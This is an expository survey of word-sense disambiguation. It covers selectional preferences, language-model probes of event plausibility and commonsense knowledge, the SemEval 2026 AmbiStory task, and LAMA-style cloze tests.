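The written-message sense of "letter" falls under the class "matter", which has a probability of 0.009 as the object of "sign". This sense accounts for 0.226 of the occurrences under "matter", so its score is 0.009 × 0.226 ≈ 0.002. Another sense of "letter", a person who lets out property, falls under "entity". That class is more probable as the object of "sign", but this sense accounts for only 0.001 of its occurrences, so the message sense has the higher score.

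| System | Answered | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 38.3% | 52.3% | 20.0% |
| Preferences, with answers copied to other uses in the same text | 45.5% | 51.1% | 23.2% |

The method in the second row assumes that a word usually keeps one sense throughout a text. Its F1 is about 32, about half the 65.6 that the most-frequent-sense baseline scores on the later, standardised version of this test. The precision also includes words that have only one sense. On ambiguous words alone, precision is 36.8%, compared with 27.3% for choosing a sense at random.

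Most of the lost recall comes from words for which the program gave no answer, either because they weren't in one of the three grammatical relations or because it had too little data. Resnik also concludes that many verbs and modifiers select too weakly to make much difference. Almost anything can be the object of "do", for example. A preference may also fit several senses equally well. "Town" can be an administrative district or a geographical area, and after "leave" the two tie because both get their score from "location". Resnik sees some merit in this, since the tie at least identifies a coarser meaning that the two senses share. In other sentences every candidate fits the verb, and choosing between them requires knowledge of the situation.

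McCarthy and Carroll's formula breaks such ties in favor of the more common sense, whatever the verb is, because P(c|v) and P(c) are the same for any two senses below the same class c. This may help explain why their system was right only 21.4% of the time on words used in something other than their first sense, while random choice was right 21.8% of the time. The preferences didn't help in these cases, where a system needs evidence from the sentence to overrule the most common sense.

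Selectional preferences were better at identifying the senses of verbs than of nouns. The sense of an ambiguous verb could be identified from its object 47.3% of the time, as when "employee" shows that "fire" means dismiss. The sense of an object could be identified from its verb only 26.8% of the time, barely above the 23.9% expected from random choice. The type of an object is fairly good evidence of a verb's sense, and it can also reveal a wrong label in the data.

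### Preferences in BERT's predictions

A language model assigns probabilities to words, and these may reflect selectional preferences even though the model has no list of classes. Metheniti, Van de Cruys and Hathout (2020), in *How Relevant Are Selectional Preferences for Transformer-based Language Models?*, tested this with BERT. They used SP-10K, a collection of about 10,000 word pairs such as "tell" and "story", each with a plausibility score from human raters. They found 145,163 sentences on British websites that covered 4,846 of these pairs. In each sentence, they hid the dependent word ("story") and recorded the probability that BERT gave it.

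They compared these probabilities with the human scores using Kendall's τ. For every two items, τ checks whether both measures put them in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

A τ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. Metheniti and colleagues also blocked BERT's attention to parts of the sentence to find out which words its predictions depended on. The table gives τ after averaging over the sentences for each word pair.

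| Hidden word | Whole sentence | Without the head word | Head word only | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of a verb | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| Object of a verb | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Adjective of a noun | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.03 |

BERT's predictions for a hidden word agree best with selectional preferences when BERT can use only the head word, which is the verb or noun that the hidden word depends on. For objects and adjectives, the agreement nearly disappears when BERT can use every word except the head word. BERT's predictions therefore depend on the head word roughly as selectional preferences would require, although the agreement is weak.

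Values with the whole sentence are likely to be fairly low, because the raters judged the pair "tell story" on its own, while BERT also takes the rest of the sentence into account, and a plausible object may not suit it. Word frequency also affects the results, as BERT gave high probabilities to common adjectives such as "new" and "old" almost regardless of the noun. Resnik's measure corrects for this by dividing P(c|v) by P(c), but Metheniti and colleagues used the raw probabilities. They could correct for frequency with their existing data by dividing the probability of "story" given only "tell" by its probability given no context. This would show how much the verb raises the probability, which is closer to a selectional preference.

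The human scores also have flaws. Raters gave "look way" 6.5 out of 10 as a verb with its direct object, though "way" isn't an object in "look that way". Metheniti and colleagues removed such pairs where they noticed them.

### Impossible and unlikely events

The plausibility of an argument often depends on the verb's other arguments as well as the verb. Both "award" and "battle" are plausible objects of "win", but an actor is more likely to win an award than a battle. In psycholinguistics, thematic fit is how well a noun matches a role in an event. It is dynamic if it also depends on the event's other participants. Resnik's measure can't represent dynamic thematic fit because it relates a verb to only one argument at a time.

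Pedinotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2021), in *Did the Cat Drink the Coffee?*, tested Transformer language models on dynamic thematic fit, which is how well a word fills a role given the verb and the participants already mentioned. They compared the Transformers with the Structured Distributional Model (SDM), which retrieves the words that usually fill the role in that context, averages their static vectors and measures how close a candidate is to the average. The Transformers did about as well as SDM, but their errors suggested that they often relied on frequent words, set phrases and familiar sentence patterns, and so generalised less well than their scores implied.

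Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, separated impossible events from unlikely ones. Their main test swaps the participants of an event. Some swaps produce an impossible event, such as "The laptop bought the teacher", and others an unlikely one, such as "The boy tutored the nanny". A model is right if it gives the original sentence a higher probability than the swapped one. For left-to-right models, a sentence's score is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. For BERT and RoBERTa, they hid the tokens in turn and added up the log-probabilities of the hidden ones.

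| | Impossible (laptop bought teacher) | Unlikely (boy tutored nanny) | Unlikely object (actor won battle) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 95% | 99% |
| MPT (30 billion parameters) | 97% | 84% | 93% |
| RoBERTa | 98% | 78% | 91% |
| BERT | 95% | 77% | 86% |
| GPT-2 | 95% | 74% | 88% |
| GPT-J | 93% | 75% | 89% |

All five models are nearly as good as people at rejecting impossible events, but they score 11 to 21 points lower than people on unlikely swaps. The human score in the first column is perfect partly because Kauf and colleagues excluded raters who didn't clearly separate the possible sentences of this type from the impossible ones. The gap between the first two columns is still much larger for the models than for people.

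Most of the impossible sentences break the simple rule that buyers are animate. This preference for a very broad class may be easy to learn because so many verbs share it. The rule doesn't help in the third column, where all the subjects are animate and all the objects inanimate, and the models' average drops from 96% to 89%. The harder cases require knowing what particular kinds of people do. For example, only one of the five models preferred "The craftsman taught the trainee" to its reverse, though human raters had a clear preference. Larger models did steadily better on the unlikely swaps.

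The accuracies on swapped sentences come from comparing two sentences with the same words, but the scores themselves depend mostly on things other than plausibility. The models' scores for the original and swapped versions of a sentence had correlations of 0.57 to 0.95, so a sentence with common words scored high in either order. Human plausibility ratings of the two versions had a slightly negative correlation. A sentence's raw probability is therefore a poor measure of the event's plausibility, for the same reason that raw word probabilities were a problem in the BERT experiment.

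The models' internal vectors also reflect participants' roles less clearly than human judgements do. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (2025) compared the vectors of sentences with the same or opposite roles, using all the hidden units in a layer. When two sentences differed in one syntactic feature, their vectors in GPT-2 and Llama 2 were more similar if the roles were the same. But in some cases with identical syntax, sentences with opposite roles had more similar vectors. Since Kauf and colleagues' models could usually distinguish who bought whom, information about roles must affect their predictions even if it makes up only a small part of the vector.

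### Word co-occurrence or a preference over classes

A model that prefers "eat bread" to "eat hammers" may have learned that "eat" takes foods, or only that "eat" and "bread" often occur together. Kauf and colleagues' swaps rule out the simplest version of the second explanation. Both sentences in a swapped pair contain the same words, so a model that had learned only which words occur together would be right half the time.

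The model could still have memorised which words occur as subjects and objects of which verbs. Kauf and colleagues included a baseline of this kind, which adds up the statistical association of a verb with its subject and with its object. It scored 66% on impossible swaps and was at chance on unlikely ones. This baseline learned from much less text than the language models, so memorised pairs might still be enough with more text. SDM, which can generalise from known participants to similar ones, reached 90% on impossible swaps.

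Rare arguments provide a better test, because a model can't have memorised pairs it has hardly ever seen. Kauf and colleagues rewrote sentences with near-synonyms, so that "The teacher bought the laptop" became "The instructor purchased the computer". Human ratings of the two versions correlated at 0.90, but the models' scores correlated at only 0.27 (BERT) to 0.56 (MPT and RoBERTa). Changing active sentences to passive ones, which keeps the main words, gave correlations of 0.79 to 0.93. The models' scores thus seem to depend more on particular words than on their meanings. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, though, because "instructor" is rarer than "teacher" and lowers a sentence's probability even if the model represents the event as equally plausible. Correlating the difference between the original and swapped versions would remove much of this effect.

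Some individual errors also involve rare words. Only two of the five models preferred "The milliner adorned the fedora" to "The fedora adorned the milliner". A model with a firm preference for animate subjects would have chosen correctly if it had learned that a milliner is a person.

Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, examined whether models follow a verb's preference for a class of nouns when word association favors a noun outside that class. They completed sentences such as "The cure for the disease was discovered by the …" with different nouns. "Guest" is possible but has little to do with cures, whereas "medication" is related but can't discover anything. They tested 35 models on the English sentences, including versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2, and some of them on similar Mandarin sentences. In this comparison, every model performed at or below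 chance, preferring the impossible word at least half the time.

Despite this result, the models seem to have a preference for animate discoverers as a class, but word association can outweigh it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that being animate makes a noun 20 times as likely in this position and being related to the topic makes it 50 times as likely. "Guest" is animate but unrelated, so it gets a factor of 20, while "medication" is related but inanimate and gets 50. The model therefore wrongly favors "medication". The same model would correctly favor "guest" over "stamp", which is neither animate nor related and gets a factor of 1. This fits the finding that the models did much better when the impossible word was unrelated to the topic.

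Frequency also explains part of the result. Michaelov and colleagues found that models did better when the possible word was common and worse when the impossible word was common. Relatedness still had an effect after they controlled for frequency. To see whether the problem disappears with scale, they tested ten sizes of the Pythia model, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, at many stages of training. As training progressed, performance improved on all the other comparisons but never rose above chance on this one.

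All the impossible sentences put an inanimate thing in an animate role, and each English comparison had only 154 pairs. The models are also much weaker than those of 2026 and were trained only to predict text. Michaelov and colleagues measured the probabilities of sentences and didn't ask the models questions, so a model that gives "medication" a higher probability than "guest" might still answer correctly if asked whether a medication can discover a cure.

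Even success with entirely new arguments wouldn't show that a model has classes like WordNet's. Metheniti and colleagues describe a method by Katrin Erk that scores an object o by its similarity to the objects o′ already observed with the verb:

fit(v,o) = Σ weight(v,o′) × similarity(o,o′)

Suppose the only known objects of "eat" are "bread", with a weight of 0.6, and "soup", with a weight of 0.4. If "quinoa" has a similarity of 0.8 to "bread" and 0.6 to "soup", its fit is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.72. If "wrench" has a similarity of 0.1 to both, its fit is 0.1. The method correctly ranks "quinoa" above "wrench" without any examples of "eat quinoa" or a class of foods.

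To distinguish the two, a researcher would need a new word that belongs to the class but otherwise has little in common with its members. Rozner and Shain's technique of teaching a model an invented word from a single sentence could provide one. The sentence might state that a "glam" is a food, in a text about car repair. If the model then gave "glam" a higher probability after "eat" but not after "repair", its predictions would reflect the word's class rather than the words it appeared with.

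## Disambiguation that needs knowledge of the world

Selectional preferences don't help when both senses of a word fit its place in the sentence. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel built a famous argument on such a case in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960). In his example, a child finds his lost toy box, and the text says, "The box was in the pen." "Pen" can mean a writing tool or a play enclosure for small children, and both can have things inside them. The sentence doesn't mention size, but readers choose the enclosure because they know that a toy box is larger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen.

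In 1949 Warren Weaver, one of the founders of machine translation, had suggested that a program could identify a word's meaning if it looked at enough of the surrounding words. Bar-Hillel replied that more text would not help here unless the machine also knew how big things are. The machine would need something like a universal encyclopaedia, and he thought nobody could write one, because people know too many facts to list. For example, someone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, and so on. He concluded that no "existing or imaginable program" could find the right sense of "pen", and that fully automatic, high-quality translation was impossible. He recommended that machines and human editors share the work.

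Bar-Hillel's prediction was wrong. Current language models translate his sentence correctly, although nobody wrote the encyclopaedia he thought they would need. He was right that choosing the correct sense of "pen" depends on facts about objects, and researchers still build tests on that idea. His own sentence has become a poor test, because linguists have quoted and explained it for more than sixty years in the kind of text that models learn from. Even without those explanations, a program could choose the enclosure with no information about size if it had learned that the word "toy" is common in texts about playpens.

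### Writing the knowledge down

Some researchers did try to collect everyday facts. ConceptNet is a network of such facts, many of which volunteers typed into a website, for example that people use a pen for writing. Havasi, Speer and Pustejovsky (2010), in *Coarse Word-Sense Disambiguation Using Common Sense*, combined it with WordNet, an extended version of WordNet's glosses, and SemCor. They represented each resource as a table with a row for each concept and a column for each feature, such as "is used for writing". To blend two tables A and B, they added them with a weight α:

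C = (1 − α)A + αB

They then reduced the blended table to its strongest patterns, so concepts with similar features got similar vectors even when nobody had entered the same facts for both. The program chose the sense whose vector was closest to the words of the sentence.

This system had an F1 of 80.8 on a 2007 test that merges closely related WordNet senses, about two points above the most-frequent-sense baseline of 78.9. The lead is hard to credit to everyday knowledge, because the blend included SemCor's labelled examples. The method also measures similarity, whereas Bar-Hillel's sentence requires comparing sizes. ConceptNet has no relation for size, and even if it did, a high similarity between "box" and "playpen" would not show which fits inside the other.

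### A translation test

A translator has to choose a sense whenever the other language has different words for the two meanings. He, Wang and colleagues (2020) built a test on this, *The Box is in the Pen*, with 1,200 Chinese sentences, each paired with a correct and an incorrect English translation. They wrote the sentences by hand so that a reader can tell which translation is right only from everyday knowledge. A system passes an item if it gives the correct translation a higher probability.

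One part of the suite covers words with two senses. The other two cover sentences with ambiguous grammar, one with further context and one without. For instance, one Chinese construction can mean either "repair the table's X" or "the X that repairs the table". The first reading is right if X is a leg, and the second if X is a hammer.

The translation systems of the time chose correctly in at most 60.1% of cases, where guessing gives 50%. Language models such as BERT and GPT-2, which judged only the English sentences, stayed below 72%. He and colleagues also measured consistency, the share of sentence pairs, such as the leg and the hammer, in which a system gets both sentences right. No translation system exceeded 31%, where guessing gives 25%.

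A system with 60% accuracy and 31% consistency would get both sentences right in 31% of pairs, exactly one right in 58% and neither in 11%. If its errors were independent, it would get both right in 36% of pairs and exactly one in 48%. The excess of half-right pairs suggests that such a system tends to prefer one reading regardless of the sentence, which accuracy alone would not show. These scores reflect the technology of 2020 and are a poor guide to current models, but scoring by pairs is still useful.

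### Short stories with rated senses

Task 5 of SemEval 2026, part of a yearly series of competitions in language processing, tests disambiguation with stories of four or five sentences. Gehring and Roth (2025) describe in *AmbiStory* how they made these stories. They took pairs of senses from a collection of puns, because a pun needs two distinct meanings that fit the same sentence. Crowdworkers wrote an ambiguous sentence for each pair, and GPT-4o added three sentences before it that set the scene without settling the meaning. Two people then each wrote an ending meant to favour a different sense.

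In one story, Alice and Jeremy grow exotic fruit. Their supply runs out, "so they went out for a date". In one ending they go to a supermarket, which favours the fruit sense of "date", and in the other they go to a Hawaiian restaurant, which favours the romantic sense.

Each of the 633 beginnings has three versions, one with each ending and one without an ending. Each version has two senses to rate, making 3,798 items in total. At least five people rated each item on a scale from 1 (the sense is impossible) to 5 (it is the only possible sense). A rater saw only one of the two senses and never saw two versions of the same story. The training and test data share no ambiguous words, so a system can't succeed by memorising how common each sense of a test word is in the training data.

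SemEval uses two measures. The first is Spearman's rank correlation between a system's ratings and the average human ratings. If there are n items without ties, and d is the difference between an item's ranks in the two lists, it is:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose people rank four items 1, 2, 3, 4 and a system ranks them 1, 3, 2, 4. Two items are off by one rank, so Σ d² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. A system whose ratings are all too high can still have a ρ of 1 if the order is right. The second measure can reveal this error because it is the share of the system's ratings that fall within one standard deviation of the human average, with a minimum tolerance of one point.

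The tolerance is wide where raters disagree. Islam and Erana (2026), in *COGNAC at SemEval-2026 Task 5*, give an example with the ratings 1, 1, 4, 4 and 5. The average is 3 and the standard deviation about 1.9, so the answers 2, 3 and 4 all count as correct, although no rater chose 2 or 3. Raters disagreed this widely in 17–18% of the development and test items, with one rating a sense impossible and another rating it the only possible one.

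The table compares results on the test data. It includes the tenth-placed system, which combines five models (Sumanathilaka, Micallef and colleagues, 2026, *SwanNLP at SemEval-2026 Task 5*).

| System | Spearman | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering 4 | – | 55.8% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 0.46 | 66.3% |
| The same model, fine-tuned on the training stories | 0.73 | 69.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 75.5% |
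| DeepSeek-V3, with four examples | 0.77 | 81.6% |
| Sumanathilaka and colleagues (10th place) | 0.72 | 79.7% |
| Islam and Erana (4th place) | 0.83 | 88% |
| SRCB (1st place) | 0.86 | 93% |
| Human upper bound | 0.83 | 89.2% |

Models clearly trailed people in 2025, but the winning team, SRCB, closed the gap a few months later. Gehring and Roth calculated the human score by comparing each rater with the others who had rated the same items, then averaging the scores of the best rater in each group. SRCB's system therefore matches the average opinion more closely than a typical rater does.

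This doesn't mean that the winner understands the stories better than people. The target is an average of several opinions, and an individual who reads a story differently from the majority loses points even if the reading is reasonable. A combination of models has an advantage here because averaging cancels individual quirks. If n models have errors of variance σ² and every two of them have a correlation of r, the variance of their average error is:

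σ² (r + (1 − r)/n)

With ten models and a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls to 0.55σ². Islam and Erana's results fit this well. On the development data, the mean of the two measures was 0.81 for their best single model and 0.89 for the average of ten models with three prompts each. The three weakest models combined also reached 0.81. It would be fairer to compare a combination of models with the average rating of five other people, which would also predict the target better than one person can.

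### What ratings show that a label cannot

In one AmbiStory item, Emma has had a long week, decides to do something about it and takes "three shots that day". Every rater gave the drink sense of "shot" a 3, meaning that another sense is just as plausible. An ordinary test, which records a single sense for each story, would have to count one of these senses as wrong. It would reward unjustified confidence and penalise half of the models that guess. With ratings, a model scores well only if its rating reflects that the story doesn't settle the question. The models Gehring and Roth tested gave the drink sense anything from 2 to 4.

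Ratings also show how much a piece of evidence should move a reader. Changing a story's ending shifted a sense's average rating by a mean of 1.18 points, but some endings barely mattered and others settled the meaning. In one story, a performer who has rehearsed for years waits for his cue in front of a large audience, with a table set. The ending says that he was ready to play snooker. Raters gave the sense "billiards stick" an average of 2.8, since someone about to play snooker on stage could still be waiting for a signal. GPT-4o gave it 4 and DeepSeek-V3 gave it 5. Gehring and Roth call words like "snooker" red herrings, because they belong to the topic of one sense but do little to make it more plausible. In a choice between only "stick" and "signal", a model that merely matched "snooker" with "stick" would have had an even chance of being marked correct.

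Most models were also less accurate on stories without an ending, though people disagreed about those stories no more than about the others. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did about equally well on stories with and without an ending. Gehring and Roth suggest that people fill gaps with an intuition that the models lack.

The ratings are an imperfect standard of correctness. Raters sometimes overlooked a rare sense. When a story described hotel blankets as "lousy", everyone accepted "very bad", but the sense "infested with lice" got only 2s and 3s. Average ratings also correlated weakly but reliably with how often a sense occurs in SemCor, so a model that simply favours common senses will agree with people to some extent.

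### Making models reason about hard cases

When a sentence requires an inference, asking the model to write it out seems sensible. Islam and Erana tested this with a five-step prompt in which the model considers the type of story, the grammar, the fit of the sense and the alternatives, then gives a rating. They compared it with a plain request for a rating and with a prompt that presents both senses together and asks for a rating of each. All the prompts asked for a brief justification or reasoning.

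| Prompt | Spearman | Accuracy | Models that beat their plain-prompt score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.72 | 72% | – |
| Five reasoning steps | 0.71 | 67% | 4 of 10 |
| Both senses together | 0.74 | 75% | 9 of 10 |

Reasoning in steps made most models worse. Islam and Erana suspect it leads to overly analytical readings that differ from people's intuitions. Presenting both senses probably helps because the scale is comparative. A rating of 4, for example, means the sense is more plausible than the others, which is hard to judge without considering them.

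Other teams divided the judgement into parts. Basil, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *UAlberta at SemEval-2026 Task 5*, combined the answers to several simpler questions. *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2026 Task 5* (2026) had GPT-4o assess the beginning, the ambiguous sentence and the ending separately and then apply rules to reach a rating, which gave an accuracy of 79.4% and a correlation of 0.73. With Gehring and Roth's simpler prompt, GPT-4o had a lower accuracy (75.5%) but a higher correlation (0.76), so separate assessments and rules seem to have improved the ratings' numerical values more than their order.

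The benefits are clearer when each sentence has one correct sense and that sense is rare. *BALANCER* (Sumanathilaka, Micallef and Hough, 2026) builds on the observation that models neglect rare senses because they have seen few examples of them. The system first discards senses that contradict the sentence. It then searches the web for two example uses of each remaining sense, so that common and rare senses have the same amount of evidence, and fixes the list if any are missing. Finally, a language model without web access uses the examples to reason about the sentence and choose a sense.

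They tested it on 42D, which has 370 instances of rare and specialised senses, and on hardEN, which has 476 instances that earlier leading systems had failed to solve. The best F1 was 86.0 on 42D and 67.0 on hardEN, compared with 78.5 and 54.2 for the best previous system. To see which parts mattered, they also ran reduced versions on 42D:

| Final model | No examples | Uneven examples from SemCor | Web search without checks | Complete system |
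|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.8 | 70.3 | 74.3 | 86.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 70.5 | 61.4 | 72.4 | 81.6 |

Giving models more examples of some senses than others worked worse than giving none, as would be expected if models favor the sense with the most examples. The examples also came from different sources, so balance may not explain the whole difference. Fine-tuning had a similar effect on the small model Qwen3-4B, raising its F1 from 66.1 to 76.2 on the ordinary test sets but lowering it from 34.2 to 10.4 on hardEN. The training data mostly cover common senses, and the model learned to favor them.

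These gains need careful interpretation because hardEN consists of instances that other systems got wrong. Several of those systems score zero on it by construction, and any system that makes different mistakes will look much better. In up to 8% of the English instances, the first step discards the correct sense, so the final model can't choose it. Sumanathilaka and colleagues report that in 94% of those cases the model didn't choose the correct sense even when they skipped this step, so the step loses few correct answers.

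More importantly for Bar-Hillel's question, the added evidence consists of example sentences rather than facts about objects. In one illustration, engineers delay a "final shot", meaning a rocket launch, because of trouble in the "upper-stage ignition sequence". A model could identify this sense by reasoning about what needs an ignition sequence, but it could also match the sentence to similar words in the examples for the launch sense.

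*An Exploration-Analysis-Disambiguation Reasoning Framework for Word Sense Disambiguation with Low-Parameter LLMs* (Sumanathilaka, Micallef and Hough, 2026) describes a related method, which trains models of at most about four billion parameters to explain their choice of sense. In one version, a program picks up to five nearby words whose vectors are closest to that of the ambiguous word, and the model's explanation refers to them. For a "bat" that someone puts into a player's bag after a match, these include "match", "player" and "bag". The small models performed about as well as GPT-4-Turbo did without training on the task. This shows that a reader can disambiguate many sentences from a few associated words, and that ordinary tests therefore rarely require more.

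### What a discriminating test has to control

"The pen was in the box" has the same words as "The box was in the pen", but here the pen is probably for writing rather than an enclosure. The two sentences are a minimal pair, meaning that they differ as little as possible while the correct sense changes. A model that always chooses the most common sense gets one of them wrong, and so does a model that considers only which words are nearby. In the method with selected neighbours, for example, "box" is the only useful neighbour in both sentences.

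Even this pair leaves a shortcut. A model may have learned that the phrase "in the pen" often refers to animals or children in an enclosure. It would then get the first sentence right from the phrase and the second from the most common sense. To exclude this, a researcher could replace the box with an invented object, a "dax", and state its size beforehand:

| Size of a dax | Sentence | How plausible is the writing tool? |
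|---|---|---|
| A shoebox | The dax was in the pen. | Impossible |
| A shoebox | The pen was in the dax. | Very plausible |
| A grain of rice | The dax was in the pen. | Plausible |

The first and third sentences are identical, so a model that relies on the phrase "in the pen" must rate them the same. Only a model that takes the size into account will rate the writing tool higher in the third. The test needs ratings rather than a choice of one correct sense, because a grain of rice also fits in a playpen and neither sense is wrong. The size comparisons may still carry associations (shoeboxes often contain small objects), but giving the size in centimetres would remove most of these. A useful test would include many such sets, with other words and other properties such as weight or temperature, and count a set as correct only if all its ratings are in the right order.

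AmbiStory's paired endings are a looser version of the same design. The beginning and the ambiguous sentence stay the same, so a fixed preference for one sense can't explain why a model's rating changes with the ending. But the official correlation pools all the items, and a model can earn part of it by rating common senses higher in every story. A stricter measure would compare changes within each story:

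change = rating with ending A − rating with ending B

Suppose people rate the fruit sense of "date" 3.8 after the supermarket ending and 2.2 after the restaurant ending. A model that gives 3 both times counts as accurate on each item, because the tolerance is at least one point in either direction. But the ending has no effect on the model's rating, while it changes the human rating by 1.6 points.

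The endings also introduce new words, and "supermarket" is associated with fruit even for a reader who hasn't followed the story. Researchers could measure how much such words contribute by giving a model the words of each ending in random order. If its ratings still changed as much as people's do, word associations would be enough to explain the result.

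## Testing commonsense relations between senses

Disambiguation tests world knowledge only indirectly, because a model can often find the right sense from a few associated words. Researchers can also test the knowledge directly. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) introduced the best-known test of this kind, LAMA (Language Model Analysis). They turn a fact such as (pen, UsedFor, writing) into a cloze prompt, "A pen is used for ___", and count a frozen model as knowing the fact if it predicts "writing".

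### What LAMA can and can't ask

To test everyday knowledge, Petroni and colleagues took 11,458 facts in 16 relations from ConceptNet. For each fact, they found a sentence written by a volunteer and hid the last part of the fact in it. The larger BERT model ranked the recorded answer first 19.2% of the time, compared with about 6% for ELMo and 4.8% for always giving the most frequent answer for a relation.

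The score counts only the recorded answer as correct. For "Birds have ___", that answer is "feathers", which BERT ranked third, after "wings" and "nests". *Common Sense Beyond English* (2021) criticises LAMA's ranking scores for this reason. Petroni and colleagues also argue that their results are a lower bound on what a model knows, since another wording of the prompt might have retrieved the fact. But the scores can also overstate what BERT knows because, as they point out, it may have learned only which words occur together.

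LAMA also requires every answer to be a single token from a list of about 21,000 that all the tested models share. Petroni and colleagues chose this rule because predicting several tokens requires extra settings, such as how to compare short answers with long ones, which would affect the score. The rule excludes answers like "computer keyboard" and most of WordNet's concepts.

The other limit is that the prompt doesn't specify the sense of the word. "A pen is used for ___" has one answer for the writing tool and another for the enclosure. The answer "pigs" counts as an error in LAMA, although the model may encode the uses of both kinds of pen.

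### Negated prompts and distracting words

Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, changed LAMA's prompts in ways that shouldn't confuse anyone who knows the facts. First they added negations. BERT completed both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly", and gave it a higher probability in the negated sentence. For the ConceptNet prompts, the larger BERT's rankings of possible answers with and without negation had an average correlation of 0.89, and its first choice stayed the same in 31% of cases.

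They suspect that the models rarely saw negated sentences in training. Negated prompts are also hard to complete because there are countless things that birds, for example, can't do, and people seldom write any of them down, so no true answer is very predictable. LAMA doesn't allow a model to decline to answer, either. In a separate experiment with an artificial language of simple sentences, BERT learned to classify unseen statements as true or false with 100% accuracy after training on that task. BERT can therefore handle negation, but predicting hidden words hadn't taught it to.

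The second experiment put a misleading word before the prompt. For example, BERT completed "Talk? Birds can ___" with "talk". The experiment used 146 ConceptNet facts that the larger BERT had originally got right, so its precision on them started at 100%.

| Word placed before the prompt | Loss of precision (points) |
|---|---|
| Random | 52.1 |
| A wrong answer that BERT had ranked highly | 82.9 |
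| The same, followed by 20 neutral sentences | 70.6 |

Kassner and Schütze conclude that BERT mostly matches the prompt to similar text instead of recalling facts. The losses are too large for a correct answer on LAMA to count as firm knowledge, but they don't show that the fact is absent. Writers often repeat a word they have just used, so a model trained on text is likely to learn to predict "talk" after "Talk?", and this tendency may outweigh the fact. For "Pigeon? A beagle is a type of ___", BERT still ranked "dog" first, but only just ahead of "pigeon".

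Dufter, Kassner and Schütze (2021), in *Static Embeddings as Efficient Knowledge Bases?*, raised another objection. They split a cloze question into two parts, finding the right type of answer and choosing the best answer of that type. For "Paris is the capital of ___", the type is country and the best answer is France. They supplied the type by limiting the candidates to the answers that occur with each relation. Then they compared BERT with a method that chooses the candidate whose static fastText vector is closest to that of "Paris". This method receives no other information about the relation, yet it was right 41.2% of the time, compared with 39.6% for BERT. It needed a vocabulary of a million tokens to do so, and scored only 26.9% with BERT's own vocabulary. The comparison used encyclopaedic facts, but any cloze test should include such a baseline.

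### Giving every sense its own token

In their 2022 paper, Loureiro and Jorge tried to remove LAMA's limits on vocabulary and ambiguity by adding a token for each of WordNet's 117,659 synsets to the larger BERT. With the resulting model, SynBERT, a prompt can refer to one particular sense of "pen", and the answer can be any concept in WordNet.

They begin with a vector for each synset, built from SemCor and glosses as in *LMMS Reloaded*. These vectors combine all of BERT's layers, so BERT can't use them directly as input. It expects vectors like those it looks up for ordinary tokens before the first layer. To convert them, Loureiro and Jorge take ordinary tokens that occur more than 100 times in a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each such token t has an input vector e(t), and they compute a second vector x(t) from its uses in the same way as a sense vector. They then find the matrix M that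 best turns one into the other, by minimising

Σ ‖M x(t) − e(t)‖²

and give each synset s with sense vector c(s) the input vector M c(s). If the vectors were single numbers, three words might have x = 1, 2 and 3 and e = 2.1, 3.9 and 6.0. The best M would be about 2, so a sense at 2.5 would get an input value of about 5. The conversion loses little information. In a test that uses only distances between sense vectors, the share of correct answers among the ten closest fell from 45.7% to 44.2%.

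BERT uses its input vectors a second time when it predicts a hidden word, comparing each of them with the vector h that it has computed for the blank. The new tokens can therefore serve as answers without any further training. Loureiro and Jorge discard the ordinary words and convert the scores z(s) of the synsets into probabilities:

P(s) = exp(z(s)) / Σ exp(z(k))

The sum runs over all synsets k. In the standard set-up, they also put the gloss of the queried sense before the prompt.

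Their main example is "mouse", which can be a rodent, a computer device or a timid person. Without sense tokens, BERT's first answers to "A mouse is made of ___" are "wood", "clay" and "bone". The table shows SynBERT's first three answers for each sense.

| Sense of "mouse" | is a kind of | wants to | is made of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodent | rat, mouse-eared bat, pocket rat | forage, feed, die | round bone, bone, leg |
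| Device | computer keyboard, computer accessory, computer memory unit | move (two senses), think | fluorocarbon plastic, glass, wire glass |
| Timid person | dummy, shy person, small person | shop talk, talk (two senses) | redwood, ironwood, yellowwood |

The answers clearly depend on the sense, and some are good. Many others are wrong and only name related concepts, such as "rat" for the rodent and "keyboard" for the computer mouse. For the timid person, SynBERT completes "is made of" with three kinds of wood, two of which were also among its first three answers when the prompt had the ordinary word "mouse". Wood may be a common way to end "is made of" when the model has no better answer. The gloss can also influence the answers. WordNet's gloss for the rodent compares it to "diminutive rats", which may be why "rat" comes first.

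### SenseLAMA and its scores

To test SynBERT on a larger scale, Loureiro and Jorge built SenseLAMA, a set of 52,000 facts, each relating two WordNet synsets. Most come from WordNet's own relations, including hypernyms, parts and antonyms. Others come from Wikidata, a collaborative database of facts, through existing links to WordNet. Others come from ConceptNet, and for these a disambiguation program chose a synset for each of the two words in the volunteer's sentence. An easier core set of 2,925 facts uses only frequent concepts and has 4,960 candidate answers instead of 117,659.

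They score the ranked answers in two ways. Precision at k (P@k) is the share of prompts for which the recorded answer is among the first k. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) also takes account of the exact position:

MRR = (1/N) Σ 1/rank(i)

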